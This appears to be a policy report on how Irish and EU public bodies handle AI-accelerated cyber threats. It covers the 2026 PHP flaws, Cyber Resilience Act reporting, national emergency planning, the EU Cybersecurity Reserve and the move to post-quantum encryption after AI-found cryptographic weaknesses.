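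Many governments chose to take their websites offline. Stanciuc (2026), in *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws*, quoted a researcher who feared that with AI "exploitation may happen instantly, on a large scale". In Britain, several council websites and some BBC servers went down.

How Irish public bodies responded is less clear. IrishCentral's *Fears of ‘wider’ cyberattack* (2026) reported advice from the UK NCSC and the US National Security Agency to take unpatched systems offline. The Irish NCSC can warn government IT teams directly, so it may have acted without publicity. Irish officials had shown they were willing to disconnect systems three weeks earlier, on 28 September, when government IT staff cut off civil servants' remote access while investigating a "potential vulnerability", as McNally reported in *Civil servants blocked from remote login* (2026).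 Losing remote access for a day is less disruptive than losing a patient booking system.

Several security companies saw attackers try to exploit the PHP flaws before the patches came out, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, and the BBC reported millions of attempts worldwide. But automated scanning produces huge numbers of attempts, and most fail. By 30 October there had been no initial wave of mass break-ins, Whittaker (2026) wrote in *PHP had a rough week for security*. He thought secrecy had given the big hosting companies time to patch, and that the flaws were too hard for most attackers to exploit. The headline of Ferreira's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), published five days later, describes the exploit as "ravag[ing]" servers, a much stronger claim than Whittaker's evidence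 supports.

On 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The shutdowns look reasonable given that officials knew on 21 October that an exploit existed and a video of it was circulating. A stolen database is also much harder to put right than a day's outage. The shutdowns may also partly explain the lack of break-ins. But governments could not shut services down every month. On 26 October, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* a further PHP flaw that could let attackers run code, which did not get an emergency patch. Public bodies need a way to decide which warnings justify closing a service and who can give the order at night.

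### What manufacturers must report

The Cyber Resilience Act puts legal duties on the companies that make digital products, from routers to industrial controllers. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to:

- send an early warning within 24 hours
- send a fuller notification within 72 hours
- send a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround available

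The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and how they can respond. If attackers used a flaw in refrigeration equipment to tamper with SuperValu's freezers in November, the manufacturer had a day from learning of it to warn the authorities. This duty is separate from the NIS2 duty on the organisation under attack, which Ireland has yet to put into law.

The reporting duty covers products already in use, but it applies to a flaw only if someone is known to be exploiting it. It would therefore not have required anyone to report the PHP flaws in August.

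Manufacturers are supposed to report through a single platform run by ENISA, rather than to each of 27 countries. Each report goes to ENISA and to the CSIRT of the country where the manufacturer has its main EU base. That CSIRT normally passes it on to the other countries concerned. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's small CSIRT could receive a large share of the reports. In July the platform was not yet working, according to CISO Community's *Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era, the view of ENISA* (2026). The platform will be an obvious target for spies, because it will hold details of flaws that have no patch. The Act therefore lets a CSIRT delay sharing a report when spreading it would be dangerous.

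The Act applies in full from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to sell products without known exploitable flaws and supply free security updates, normally for at least five years. They will also have to keep a list of the software components in each product. With such a list, a hospital could have checked in minutes whether its booking system contained PHP. Manufacturers will not have to show the list to customers, but a public body can ask for it in a contract.

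These later duties apply only to products that reach the market after that date or change substantially afterwards. A council that bought a router in 2025 could keep using it for years without their protection. The Act excludes medical devices because they have their own EU rules, so it will not cover the old hospital scanner. The PHP Foundation would probably have only the lighter duties the Act sets for nonprofit supporters of open-source software, which carry no fines. But a company that sells a product containing PHP is responsible for the whole product.

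### How long to keep a flaw secret

Coordinated disclosure means keeping a flaw private until a patch is ready, as the PHP Foundation tried to do. Under NIS2, each country names a CSIRT that can put a researcher in touch with a supplier, protect the researcher's anonymity and help several suppliers agree on a disclosure date.

AI makes it riskier to keep a flaw secret for a long time. Suppose there is a 5% chance each week that an attacker independently finds the flaw. The chance is about 19% over four weeks and about 40% over ten (1 − 0.95^10). But four weeks might not have been enough to write and test the PHP repair, and a faulty patch on millions of servers could have caused another emergency. Amazon's evidence shows that some attackers did know about the flaws early, although nobody has established whether they found them independently or stole the details.

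The European Commission wants member states to update their disclosure policies to account for AI-enabled exploitation. In the Action Plan, it also asked the NIS Cooperation Group to revise its guidance and called for a review of the international standards on which that guidance is based. This work was to begin in the third quarter of 2026, and the plan sets no end date.

The European Union Vulnerability Database can help public bodies decide which published flaws to fix first. ENISA opened it in 2025, as NIS2 required. Anyone can look up a flaw to see which products it affects, how severe it is and whether attackers are using it. The Commission wants ENISA to prepare the database for more reports and connect it better with national and global databases. The database will be most useful to organisations that know what software they have.

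### Open-source software and automated repair

Open-source software is a sensible place to start because one repair can protect thousands of organisations. The Commission cites a report by Black Duck, a company that sells tools for finding software flaws. The report found open-source code in 98% of the software it examined. In critical infrastructure industries, about 80% of codebases had at least one high-risk or critical flaw, though a flawed component is not always exploitable in the product that contains it. Much of this code has few maintainers. According to Whittaker, the PHP Foundation says bug reports are increasing while its number of contributors stays about the same.

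Under the Action Plan, ENISA is to identify the open-source components that matter most to critical infrastructure and find sponsors for them. Sponsors, such as governments, power companies or CERT-EU, could lend the maintainers staff, AI models or tools. ENISA also plans a catalogue of AI services for repairing flaws. Sponsorship is voluntary, so it depends on organisations paying for work that also benefits their competitors. Sponsorship might have helped PHP in 2024, when its foundation had too few people who understood the relevant code, but the maintainers would still have faced a hard choice between breaking old websites and leaving the flaw in place.

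Entrants in the Grand Challenge, the planned competition for AI repair tools, would test their systems in realistic conditions before organisations across Europe could use them. The most useful system for a hospital would write a patch, work out which machines it affects, test it and prepare a way to undo it, because the later steps take longer than writing the code.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
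|---|---|
| Reporting of exploited flaws by manufacturers | Law since 11 September 2026 |
| Rest of the Cyber Resilience Act | Applies from 11 December 2027 |
| Single reporting platform | Not yet working at last report, in July |
| European Union Vulnerability Database | Operating; upgrade promised |
| New disclosure guidance | Promised, with no completion date |
| Open-source campaign | Pilot due by the end of December |
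| Grand Challenge | Launch due by the end of December |

### What ENISA and CERT-EU advise

ENISA published its recommendations in July after consulting the people who would have to carry them out. Those consulted expected that attackers would more often have exploits before fixes were available, and worried that a stream of urgent patches would interrupt services. They wanted organisations to move staff from finding flaws to ranking and repairing them. They also wanted people to approve what AI tools do during an incident, and networks to be built on the assumption that an intruder is already inside.

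Some of this advice conflicts. CISO Community's summary also calls for defences that detect and respond "at machine speed", but requiring a person to approve each step will slow them down. A hospital could let software disconnect an infected laptop automatically but require a doctor or manager to agree before it shuts down the patient record system.

CERT-EU's April analysis recommends phishing-resistant login, which still matters because a stolen password can get an intruder into a fully patched network. CERT-EU's flaw-finding agents run on publicly available models, so an Irish department could build something similar without access to Mythos. Staff would still have to check the results, and a department with a backlog of 300 known flaws should probably deal with those before looking for more.

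The Commission tells critical organisations to patch faster and to plan for more frequent attacks. It also wants national regulators to take AI into account when supervising them. But the Action Plan does not give a target, such as 48 hours for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. A single deadline would suit a website better than a water treatment plant, but without any number, managers can't easily tell whether they are patching fast enough, and regulators have little to measure them against.

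### Does AI favour defenders in the long run?

Optimists argue that each program contains a limited number of flaws, and that its makers can use AI to search for them before attackers do. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says this happened with PHP. But the Commission wrote in July that AI finds flaws faster than it helps repair them, which creates "a structural imbalance to the advantage of the attackers".

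Both could be right over different periods. Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws, AI finds 10% of the remaining ones each month, and its makers can repair 50 a month. They learn of 100 flaws in the first month, 90 in the second and 81 in the third. The backlog grows to about 172 after seven months, then shrinks as new discoveries become rarer, and is gone by the end of the 17th month. Attackers have an advantage for well over a year, but afterwards the program is much safer.

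The example leaves out the new flaws that programmers add, and AI lets programmers write code faster. If new code added more than 50 flaws a month, the makers would never catch up at that repair rate. They could avoid this by checking new code with AI before releasing it, or by using programming languages that rule out whole classes of error, which the Commission recommends.

The optimistic argument also applies better to software makers than to their customers. OpenAI may be right that AI found the PHP flaws before attackers did, but human auditors had found one of them in 2024, and some attackers were exploiting the flaws before most users could get the patch. A model can help a supplier fix a flaw early, but it can't help a council that doesn't know it has the software or a hospital whose version is too old to patch.

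For public bodies in 2026, the Commission's view fits the evidence better. They would benefit most from having fewer systems to patch themselves. The large hosting companies received the PHP fix in advance, so a council whose website was with one of them may have had the fix before it read the warning. Moving more services to such companies would speed up patching, but it would make the State depend more on a few suppliers, and a failure at one of them could affect many public bodies at once. Hospitals would still have to look after equipment that must stay on their premises.

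## Who would handle a large attack?

If an attack disabled several Irish public services at once, the NCSC would lead the national response, but each organisation would still run its own systems and decide whether to switch them off. Ireland's emergency plan brings the responsible officials together within an hour. The EU can supply information quickly but would take longer to provide private specialists. The public learns very little about how Irish exercises went, so it is hard to judge how well this would work.

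### The first hours

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Saturday a criminal group's AI agents start exploiting a new flaw in software that many public bodies use for remote access. By 3 a.m. two hospitals can't open patient records. By 4 a.m. the welfare payments system is down and a water company has lost contact with some of its pumping stations.

Night staff at the hospitals would probably notice the attack first. The NCSC might also learn of it from a regulator, its own monitoring or a foreign partner. Under the plan, victims should report "swiftly", although a designated hospital still has 72 hours by law. If the damage stayed within the health service, the Department of Health would lead the response, with advice from the NCSC.

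The plan has an intermediate stage called Warning Mode, which either the NCSC or the responsible department can start when an emergency looks likely. The Office of Emergency Planning, part of the Department of Defence, then emails everyone with a role in the plan. The NCSC would send technical details of the attack to other likely victims so they could look for the same intruder.

The NCSC's plan defines a cyber emergency as an incident that needs a coordinated national response. The incident must also cause or threaten death, serious injury, or damage to property, the environment or the economy, or else significant incidents in at least two critical sectors. By 4 a.m. the imagined attack would qualify, and the NCSC or the Minister for Justice could declare an emergency, skipping Warning Mode if necessary. They could do so without knowing who was responsible, or whether anyone had ordered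 the intrusion, because the plan's list of threats includes technical failure and human error.

The Office of Emergency Planning would then have an hour to convene the National Emergency Coordination Group. Every member of the government's emergency planning task force must attend the first meeting. After that, the NCSC's director or deputy would chair a smaller group, including the Gardaí, the Defence Forces, the Attorney General's office and the affected departments. The plan's sample agenda starts with urgent decisions. The group would also choose a spokesperson and agree what has to happen before the emergency can end.

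| Step | Who decides | Time limit in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Report the incident | The affected organisation | "Swiftly" |
| Start Warning Mode | NCSC or the responsible department | None |
| Declare an emergency | NCSC or Minister for Justice | None |
| Hold the first meeting | Office of Emergency Planning convenes it | One hour |
| Disconnect a network | The affected organisation, if the NCSC asks | None |
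| End the emergency | The coordination group, by consensus | None |

The NCSC's technical team can make its own operational decisions without waiting for the meeting and report to the chair afterwards. The slowest decision may instead be at the water company, where somebody has to agree at 4 a.m. to disconnect a system that other people depend on.

### Gardaí, soldiers and contractors

Under the plan, NCSC staff, police and officials would work together on site in the most serious category of incident. The NCSC was aiming for 70 staff by July 2026, and many of them do other work, so it could not send a full team to every hospital, council and water plant in a widespread attack. It can put victims in touch with private security companies, but the victim signs the contract and the NCSC accepts no liability for the company's work. A hospital without a contract already in place would have to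 negotiate one during the attack.

The Gardaí would start a criminal investigation once a victim reported the attack. Restoring essential services takes priority, but technicians are supposed to copy evidence before wiping a machine or while rebuilding it. If the technicians and detectives can't agree, the coordination group tries to settle the dispute.

Once their own networks were safe, the Defence Forces could lend technicians and equipment to the NCSC, along with people and transport for the recovery. An attack that also threatened military networks would therefore reduce the help available to the NCSC at a time when it needed more.

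The military has been building a specialised cyber unit. In April 2025 the defence minister told the Dáil that the Defence Forces had established a Joint Cyber Defence Command able to carry out "full-spectrum operations" (Oireachtas, *Dáil Éireann Debate*, 2025). A €2.6 million cyber defence facility should open in March 2027, O'Keeffe reported. The Defence Forces also promised to work more closely with the NCSC on "emergency and crisis scenarios" (Irish Examiner, *Defence Forces faces rising cyber risks, according to new strategy*).

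If an attack crossed the border with Northern Ireland, Ireland's NCSC would deal first with the UK NCSC, and the two would then bring in the Northern Ireland Executive. British and Irish officials have a standing working group on infrastructure that depends on systems in both jurisdictions.

### When the emergency ends

The coordination group can end the emergency once essential services are running at an acceptable level. It would normally want working backups, restored communications, a known cause and the start of a repair plan first. The last repairs could take months longer, as they did at the HSE. If the attack was under control but hospitals still had thousands of appointments to rearrange, the NCSC could hand the lead to the Department of Health.

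The Department of Justice then chairs a review. This is awkward because the department is responsible for the NCSC, which would have led the response. After the 2021 attack, the HSE published an independent review that was blunt about the HSE's failings. The emergency plan does not require the department's review to be independent or published.

### The 2024 plan and the draft strategy

In February 2026 the government promised to update the emergency plan, and the NCSC published a new version in May. According to its version history, the changes were "to reflect new parent Dept.", since the NCSC had moved to the Department of Justice. The plan's substance dates from May 2024. The Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland's plan to deal with cyber-emergencies* reported that the NCSC had based the plan on exercises in 2022 and 2023 and on lessons from the HSE attack.

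At that time, no AI model could take over a whole simulated network. Most of the plan does not depend on what tools the attackers use, and a committee with a clear chair is as useful against AI agents as against human hackers. But the NCSC missed an opportunity to reconsider the timing. The plan sets no target for how quickly to reach every exposed organisation or disconnect an infected network.

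The "draft cyber defence plan" that O'Keeffe reported in July is a draft of the civilian National Cyber Security Strategy. Its targets run to the end of 2030, and much of it concerns the duties in NIS2. The draft describes the threat to Ireland as "disproportionate" because so many technology companies have their European headquarters there. Public consultation closed on 21 August, and by early December there was no report that the government had adopted the strategy. The promised expansion of the NCSC could provide more responders in a future emergency, but the 2024 arrangements apply for now.

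Ireland also lacks a National Security Strategy. The Defence Forces warned in confidential assessments that this would lead to an "incoherent military defence of the State’s sovereignty and territorial integrity", according to The Irish Times' *State’s ability to defend itself compromised by lack of security strategy* (2026).

### What the EU can supply

The EU's help begins with information shared through the CSIRTs network, which connects the technical teams of the member states. If Irish analysts identified the server controlling the AI agents, they could send its address to the other teams, which could block it and check whether any of their own hospitals had contacted it.

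EU-CyCLONe, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network, connects the senior officials who manage cyber crises. They compare the effects in different countries and prepare decisions for ministers. If the network enters its warning or full activation mode over an attack elsewhere, Ireland's plan automatically enters the same mode for the affected sectors. Irish officials could therefore start preparing before any Irish service fails.

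In June 2025 the Council of the EU adopted a plan for cyber crises, often called the Cyber Blueprint, which is separate from the guide to structured access that the Commission has promised. The plan replaced one from 2017 and describes who should do what at the technical, operational and political levels, from detection to recovery. It is a recommendation, so states can depart from it. The rotating presidency, which Ireland holds until the end of December, has a part in the political response, so Irish ministers might have to chair the EU's crisis talks while their own country is under attack.

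Ireland could turn to the EU Cybersecurity Reserve for people to do the repairs. The Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, created this pool of private security companies contracted to help during serious incidents. The European Commission describes the Act as adding "operational mechanisms" to the duties in laws such as NIS2.

ENISA runs the reserve. In the imagined attack, the request would work like this:

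- The NCSC describes the affected organisations, the likely harm, the help it wants and what Ireland has already done.
- ENISA assesses the request and must answer within 48 hours.
- If it agrees, a company from the reserve works with the victims under an agreement that also covers liability.

If the NCSC applied at 6 a.m. on Saturday, it might not get an answer until 6 a.m. on Monday. ENISA could answer much sooner, but the reserve is better suited to investigation and recovery than to stopping an attack in its first hours. The Act can also fund technical help that one member state gives another.

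The reserve is small. In August 2025 the Commission gave ENISA €36 million to run it for three years, or €12 million a year. If a team of ten specialists costs €20,000 a day (an assumed price), the money would buy:

12,000,000 ÷ 20,000 = 600 team-days a year

One team working for four months on a recovery like the HSE's would use about 120 of those days, a fifth of the year's total.

ENISA pays for some of this capacity in advance, so money could be wasted in a year with few attacks. The Act therefore lets states use the leftover time for preparation. A company that had reserved 20 days for emergencies could use them to look for weaknesses in an Irish hospital's network, or to rehearse an attack with its staff. For a country with as many old systems as Ireland, these tests could be more useful than the emergency help. But ENISA has to avoid converting the time too early, because that would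 leave less for an attack late in the contract.

### Sanctions, mutual assistance and neutrality

Since 2019 the EU has been able to impose asset freezes and travel bans on people and organisations behind serious cyberattacks, and it first did so in 2020. All member governments have to agree, and they need enough evidence to name those responsible. The Irish government would decide, on the NCSC's advice, whether to publicly blame another state, which it has never formally done. Sanctions might deter a later attack, but they would not restore hospital records, and they are useless against an AI agent that acted without orders.

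The EU treaties also contain two clauses on helping a member state. The solidarity clause covers terrorist attacks and disasters, and the mutual assistance clause covers "armed aggression" on a member state's territory. A cyberattack would probably have to cause damage comparable to a physical attack to qualify as armed aggression, so ransomware in a payments system almost certainly would not qualify.

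Neutrality doesn't prevent Ireland from using either clause. A protocol to the treaties lets Ireland decide what help to give another state, consistent with its policy of military neutrality. For example, Ireland could send technicians to repair a Polish hospital's network without sending troops. The CSIRTs network, EU-CyCLONe and the reserve are civilian arrangements, so neutrality is even less of an obstacle to using them.

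By staying outside NATO, Ireland gives up membership of a scheme in which the alliance's 32 members give each other remote help during cyber incidents. The members practised this in a 2025 exercise, according to Janes, a defence publisher, and Ireland took part as a partner, alongside Austria and Switzerland. The Cabinet has also approved joining a European Defence Agency network of military response teams, Sherlock reports in *Cabinet approves Irish involvement in cyber-threat network*.

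Ireland's neutrality does not protect it from criminals, who choose victims for money, or from flaws in software that other countries also use. Security experts quoted by O’Keeffe (2026), in *Ireland 'decades-behind' Europe in intelligence-gathering and contribution to EU security*, complained that the Irish public had come to see neutrality as "a shield against all foes".

### Exercises without published results

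Ireland regularly practises for cyberattacks. The NCSC has rehearsed an attack on the energy sector with the country's main electricity and gas network operators, and the government called the exercise successful (Government of Ireland, *National Cyber Security Centre conducts successful emergency exercise simulating cyberattack*). In October 2026, members of the Naval Service and Defence Forces joined researchers and students in Cork for a simulated attack on a port and a ship (Kitson, 2026, *Maritime cyber attack simulation tests Ireland’s defences*).

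The largest exercises are international. In 2025, the NCSC led Ireland's part in Locked Shields, when nearly 220 people from Ireland, the US, Bulgaria and Greece formed one team, according to the Government of Ireland's *Ireland partakes in the world’s largest 'live-fire' cyber defence exercise*. The team had to protect simulated systems from attacks in real time.

Later that year Ireland took part in NATO's Cyber Coalition. Between 65 and 70 people worked each day for eight days at McKee Barracks in Dublin, according to the Irish Examiner's *Defence Forces take part in world’s biggest cyber exercise*. They included reservists and experts from companies and universities, the kind of people Ireland would need in a real emergency. RTÉ's *Irish Defence Forces in world's largest cyber wargame* reported that the teams were responding to attacks on fictitious countries.

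This year's exercise was larger and more realistic. According to The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026), more than 1,800 people from 34 countries faced threats designed for each nation, and the Irish teams defended a "virtual State". InternetUA's *НАТО провело в Естонії найбільші кібернавчання в історії Альянсу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, describes simulated coordinated attacks on energy, aviation and railways in eastern Europe and the Balkans. A NATO official said preparations for a real Russian cyberattack, on Polish energy and heating plants in December 2025, had begun about nine months earlier. AI could shorten that preparation and leave defenders with fewer chances to discover the intruder.

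Kovacs (2026) reports in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* that NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, which Ireland belongs to, introduced AI agents into the exercise in November. Crossed Swords trains people in offensive operations, but Irish hospitals and councils would benefit more from practising defence against AI agents.

These exercises show that Irish civilian, military and private specialists have worked together under pressure. They are much weaker evidence that the emergency plan works, because a simulated network doesn't include practical problems such as a hospital manager who is afraid to disconnect the laboratory or a council whose only network engineer is on holiday.

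The NCSC's national exercise before the EU presidency was a closer test of the plan, but in June the NCSC described it in one sentence and gave no results. Outsiders don't know how long officials took to declare an emergency, which organisations they failed to reach, or whether the attackers in the scenario used AI.

Keeping some of this secret makes sense, since a list of weak points would help attackers. But the NCSC could publish the response times and the main lessons without naming the organisations. ENISA did something similar after a 2022 exercise that simulated attacks on European healthcare.

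### If many countries are hit in the same hours

The imagined Saturday attack would be much harder to handle if the same AI agents were also breaking into hospitals and power companies across Europe. The emergency plan assumes that Ireland can get help from elsewhere, but in a widespread attack other countries would be asking for help too.

If ten countries each needed three teams from the reserve, those 30 teams would use up the 600 team-days in 20 days, even if the companies could find enough people at once. ENISA would have to prioritise requests by factors such as the incident's severity, the kind of organisation affected and the risk of the attack spreading. Two Irish hospitals might have to wait behind a national electricity grid. Other governments would need their own technicians at home, and the private companies would also have banks and manufacturers to look after.

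Decisions would be a bottleneck too. Suppose 40 Irish public bodies use the flawed software, four NCSC officers are on duty, and each call to persuade a manager to disconnect takes 15 minutes:

40 × 15 ÷ 4 = 150 minutes

If the agents broke into another body every five minutes, they could reach 30 of the 40 before the officers finished calling. If each body had already authorised its night staff to disconnect after an agreed warning, the NCSC could alert all 40 with one message. The NCSC would need no new legal powers, because each body would have decided for itself in advance.

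Automatic disconnection would be faster still, but a false alarm could stop 40 services at once. The bodies could limit this risk by cutting only remote access automatically and keeping a person in charge of systems that patients or water supplies depend on. In October, governments took websites offline at short notice over the PHP flaws, but they had a warning before any wave of break-ins, and a website is easier to live without than a patient record system.

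In a large attack, EU countries could keep sharing information more easily than staff. An analyst in Lisbon who works out how to block the agents can send the method to 27 countries as easily as to one, and the CSIRTs network exists to share such information. But an Irish hospital could use the method only if someone was on duty to receive it and knew which machines to change. For the first two or three days, Ireland would have to rely mostly on its own technicians, companies already under contract and services that can run on paper.

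## Is public-sector encryption being replaced in time?

Irish and European public bodies are probably not replacing their encryption fast enough to protect records that must stay secret for decades. The EU aims to replace it in the most sensitive systems by the end of 2030, a date officials chose with quantum computers in mind. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that, while testing new models, they had found mathematical weaknesses in encryption already in use. There is no public evidence that anyone has used these weaknesses to read a government's data, and the replacement methods still appear sound.

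### What encryption and signatures protect

When a family doctor sends a patient's record to a hospital over the internet, encryption scrambles it so that only the hospital's computer can read it. The doctor's and hospital's computers first have to agree on a secret key while someone may be listening. They do this with public-key cryptography, which relies on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. In RSA, a method from the 1970s, the easy calculation is multiplying two large prime numbers, and the hard one is working out which two primes produced the result. Elliptic-curve methods rely on a different problem and need much shorter keys.

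A digital signature uses the same kind of mathematics to show who issued a file and that nobody has altered it. A hospital's computers check the supplier's signature before installing an update, and border equipment checks the signature on a passport chip. An attacker who could forge signatures could send the hospital malicious software that looked like a genuine update.

Forgery becomes possible only once a method has failed. Encrypted records are at risk earlier, because a spy can copy them today and keep them until someone finds a way to read them. The US National Security Agency (NSA) was already warning about this in 2023. Its latest warning, quoted in Slashdot's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), says adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" for this purpose. A record is at risk if:

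years until the new encryption is in place + years the record must stay secret > years until the old method fails

Suppose a hospital needs four years to replace its encryption, and a psychiatric record must stay private for 50 years. A spy who copies a new record just before the change will be able to expose the patient if the old encryption is broken within 54 years from today. Finishing in one year would protect three more years of new records, but not those already copied.

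### Quantum computers and mathematical shortcuts

Until this year, officials worried mainly about quantum computers. Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve methods, but nobody has built one close to the necessary size. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first standards for post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but should withstand attacks from quantum ones. The two main methods are ML-KEM, for agreeing on shared keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. The security of both depends on the difficulty of solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

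An AI model could weaken encryption by finding a mathematical shortcut, and the attack might run on ordinary computers. Governments can follow the progress of quantum hardware over years, but a shortcut can appear within days, and whoever finds it can keep it secret. AI could also find shortcuts against post-quantum methods.

### HAWK, factoring and lattices

In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate for a US post-quantum signature standard. Experts had been examining HAWK for two years. The model found the attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000.

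Halving a scheme's strength from 128 bits to 64 makes an attack 2^64 (about 18 billion billion) times easier, because each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so the attack exposed no state system, but it showed that two years of expert review can miss a serious weakness.

In September the website PostQuantum.com reported that researchers had used Claude to factor RSA-896, a test number 896 bits long. This came 16 days after the factoring of RSA-260, which is slightly shorter. Government RSA keys should be at least 2,048 bits long. For a number N, the work needed by the best published method is roughly:

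work ≈ e^(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this estimate, factoring a 2,048-bit key takes over 30 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896, and factoring a 3,072-bit key takes almost four million times as much work as factoring a 2,048-bit key. The records therefore do not directly endanger government keys, unless a model finds a much better method than the one the formula describes.

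On 30 November Anthropic published an attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA that unreleased Claude models had found. TechSpot reported in *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) that the attack needs a quantum computer and beats existing attacks only at key sizes much larger than those in use. At current sizes it is considerably slower. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that independent cryptographers agreed the attack leaves today's security intact. Anthropic still recommends ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though it said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

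### The weaknesses that remain secret

On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying that cryptography. The companies said NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. They will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

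Nobody with official knowledge has named the weak methods. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) tried to work them out from the NSA's advice. He noticed that the NSA told organisations to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, which puts the common 256-bit curves, P-256 and Curve25519, under suspicion. The advice did not list RSA as a problem. He also inferred that the attack needs no quantum computer, because the NSA mentioned no breakthrough in building one.

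Matishak and Martin (2026) give another explanation for the list in *Feds*, which is that the NSA had not approved any of the listed methods for national security systems. They add that the NSA's guidance does not describe the methods as broken. But later reports support Valsorda. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (Slashdot, 8 December 2026) relays a New York Times report that the weakness is in a version of elliptic-curve cryptography and can be exploited without a quantum computer. A weakness in 256-bit curves is now the most likely explanation.

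Cryptographers may call a method broken when an attack is much faster than it should be, even if the attack is still impractical. A 256-bit elliptic curve should take about 2^128 steps to break. If a new attack needed only 2^100 steps, a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would still take about 40,000 years. If someone later improved the attack to 2^80 steps, the same computer would finish in two weeks.

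Experts who urged calm on 3 December said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). The companies have since confirmed that the weaknesses exist, but not that anyone can exploit them in practice. Valsorda suggests that the threat may not be widespread because few organisations could pay for the attack. A foreign intelligence service might be able to pay, so this is less reassuring for a foreign ministry than for a shop.

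### Which keys governments use

Governments use different key sizes for different jobs. For the root keys used to certify all the others in a system, the NSA temporarily advises 3,072-bit RSA or P-384, and allows 2,048-bit RSA for some older equipment. According to Valsorda, ordinary web connections without post-quantum protection mostly use P-256 or X25519, the key-agreement method based on Curve25519. A citizen filing a tax return online may therefore depend on one of the suspect curves even if the government protects its classified networks with something stronger.

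None of the results made public in 2026 broke a government system in use. Only the secret findings seem to affect keys of the sizes governments use.

### Warnings and deadlines

The NSA warned the owners and suppliers of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who works on cryptography, called such a warning "quite rare" in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (2026). Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other technology companies backed the warning the same day. It has no legal force in Europe, but European public bodies buy much of their software from these companies and will probably get post-quantum methods through the companies' updates.

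The UK NCSC also called for urgent action, but on its existing timetable. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026) gives 1 January 2031 as the target date for the highest-priority work.

The NIS Cooperation Group set the EU's dates in a roadmap published in June 2025. By the end of 2026, every member state should have a national plan and have started planning and testing the replacement of encryption in its high- and medium-risk systems. This includes finding out where organisations use vulnerable cryptography and which suppliers they depend on. The roadmap is a recommendation, so the Commission cannot take a state to court for missing its dates.

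| Who is moving | Target |
|---|---|
| EU member states | First steps by the end of 2026; high-risk uses by the end of 2030; medium-risk uses, and as many others as feasible, by the end of 2035 |
| US government agencies | Most important systems by 2030 for keys and 2031 for signatures; everything by 2035 |
| UK organisations | Highest-priority work by 1 January 2031 |
| Google's recommendation | 2029 |
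| Anthropic and OpenAI, for their own systems | First half of 2027 |

Anthropic and OpenAI know the weaknesses in existing encryption, and they have brought their own deadline for replacing it forward by several years. This suggests that government deadlines are too late for the most sensitive data. The companies benefit from publicity about how powerful their models are, but moving their own systems is expensive, so the earlier deadline is better evidence than a press statement. According to Soghoian, NIST has promised a faster timetable for retiring the old methods. The EU has good reason to do the same for records that must stay secret for a long time.

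Replacing encryption too quickly is also risky. Soghoian fears a repeat of the year 2000 computer upgrades without the years of planning and testing. A failed change could disconnect a hospital from its laboratory, which would harm patients sooner than a spy reading old records would. Public bodies could reduce both risks by starting with the connections that carry their most sensitive long-lived data and testing the change there before extending it to other systems.

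### What Ireland has begun

*Update encryption tech 'without delay', cyber security agency warns* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reported on 4 December that the Irish NCSC had called for action after the NSA's warning. The day before, Barry Andrews, an Irish member of the European Parliament, had said that banks and other critical infrastructure must upgrade "as soon as possible". He also pointed out that member states were supposed to start upgrading by the end of the year, according to *Ireland must upgrade IT systems amid cyberattacks, warns Andrews* (Finnerty, 2026).

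It is unclear how much work the Irish State has started. The NCSC's appeal for action "without delay" is the clearest public step so far, but it sets no date and is not the national plan that the EU roadmap calls for. If Ireland has such a plan, it has drawn little public attention. The government would need to decide which department goes first, who pays and when each department must finish. If it spends 2027 finding out which encryption methods public bodies use, it will have three years left to buy, test and install replacements for the high-risk ones.

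Irish law adds little pressure to replace public-sector encryption. Regulators cannot yet enforce the encryption duty in NIS2, and data protection law does not specify which encryption methods to use.

Ireland also depends on other countries for information. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the US government, but it is not clear whether anyone has told European authorities which methods to replace first. Irish departments have to rely on hints in American advice and on what outsiders like Valsorda can deduce.

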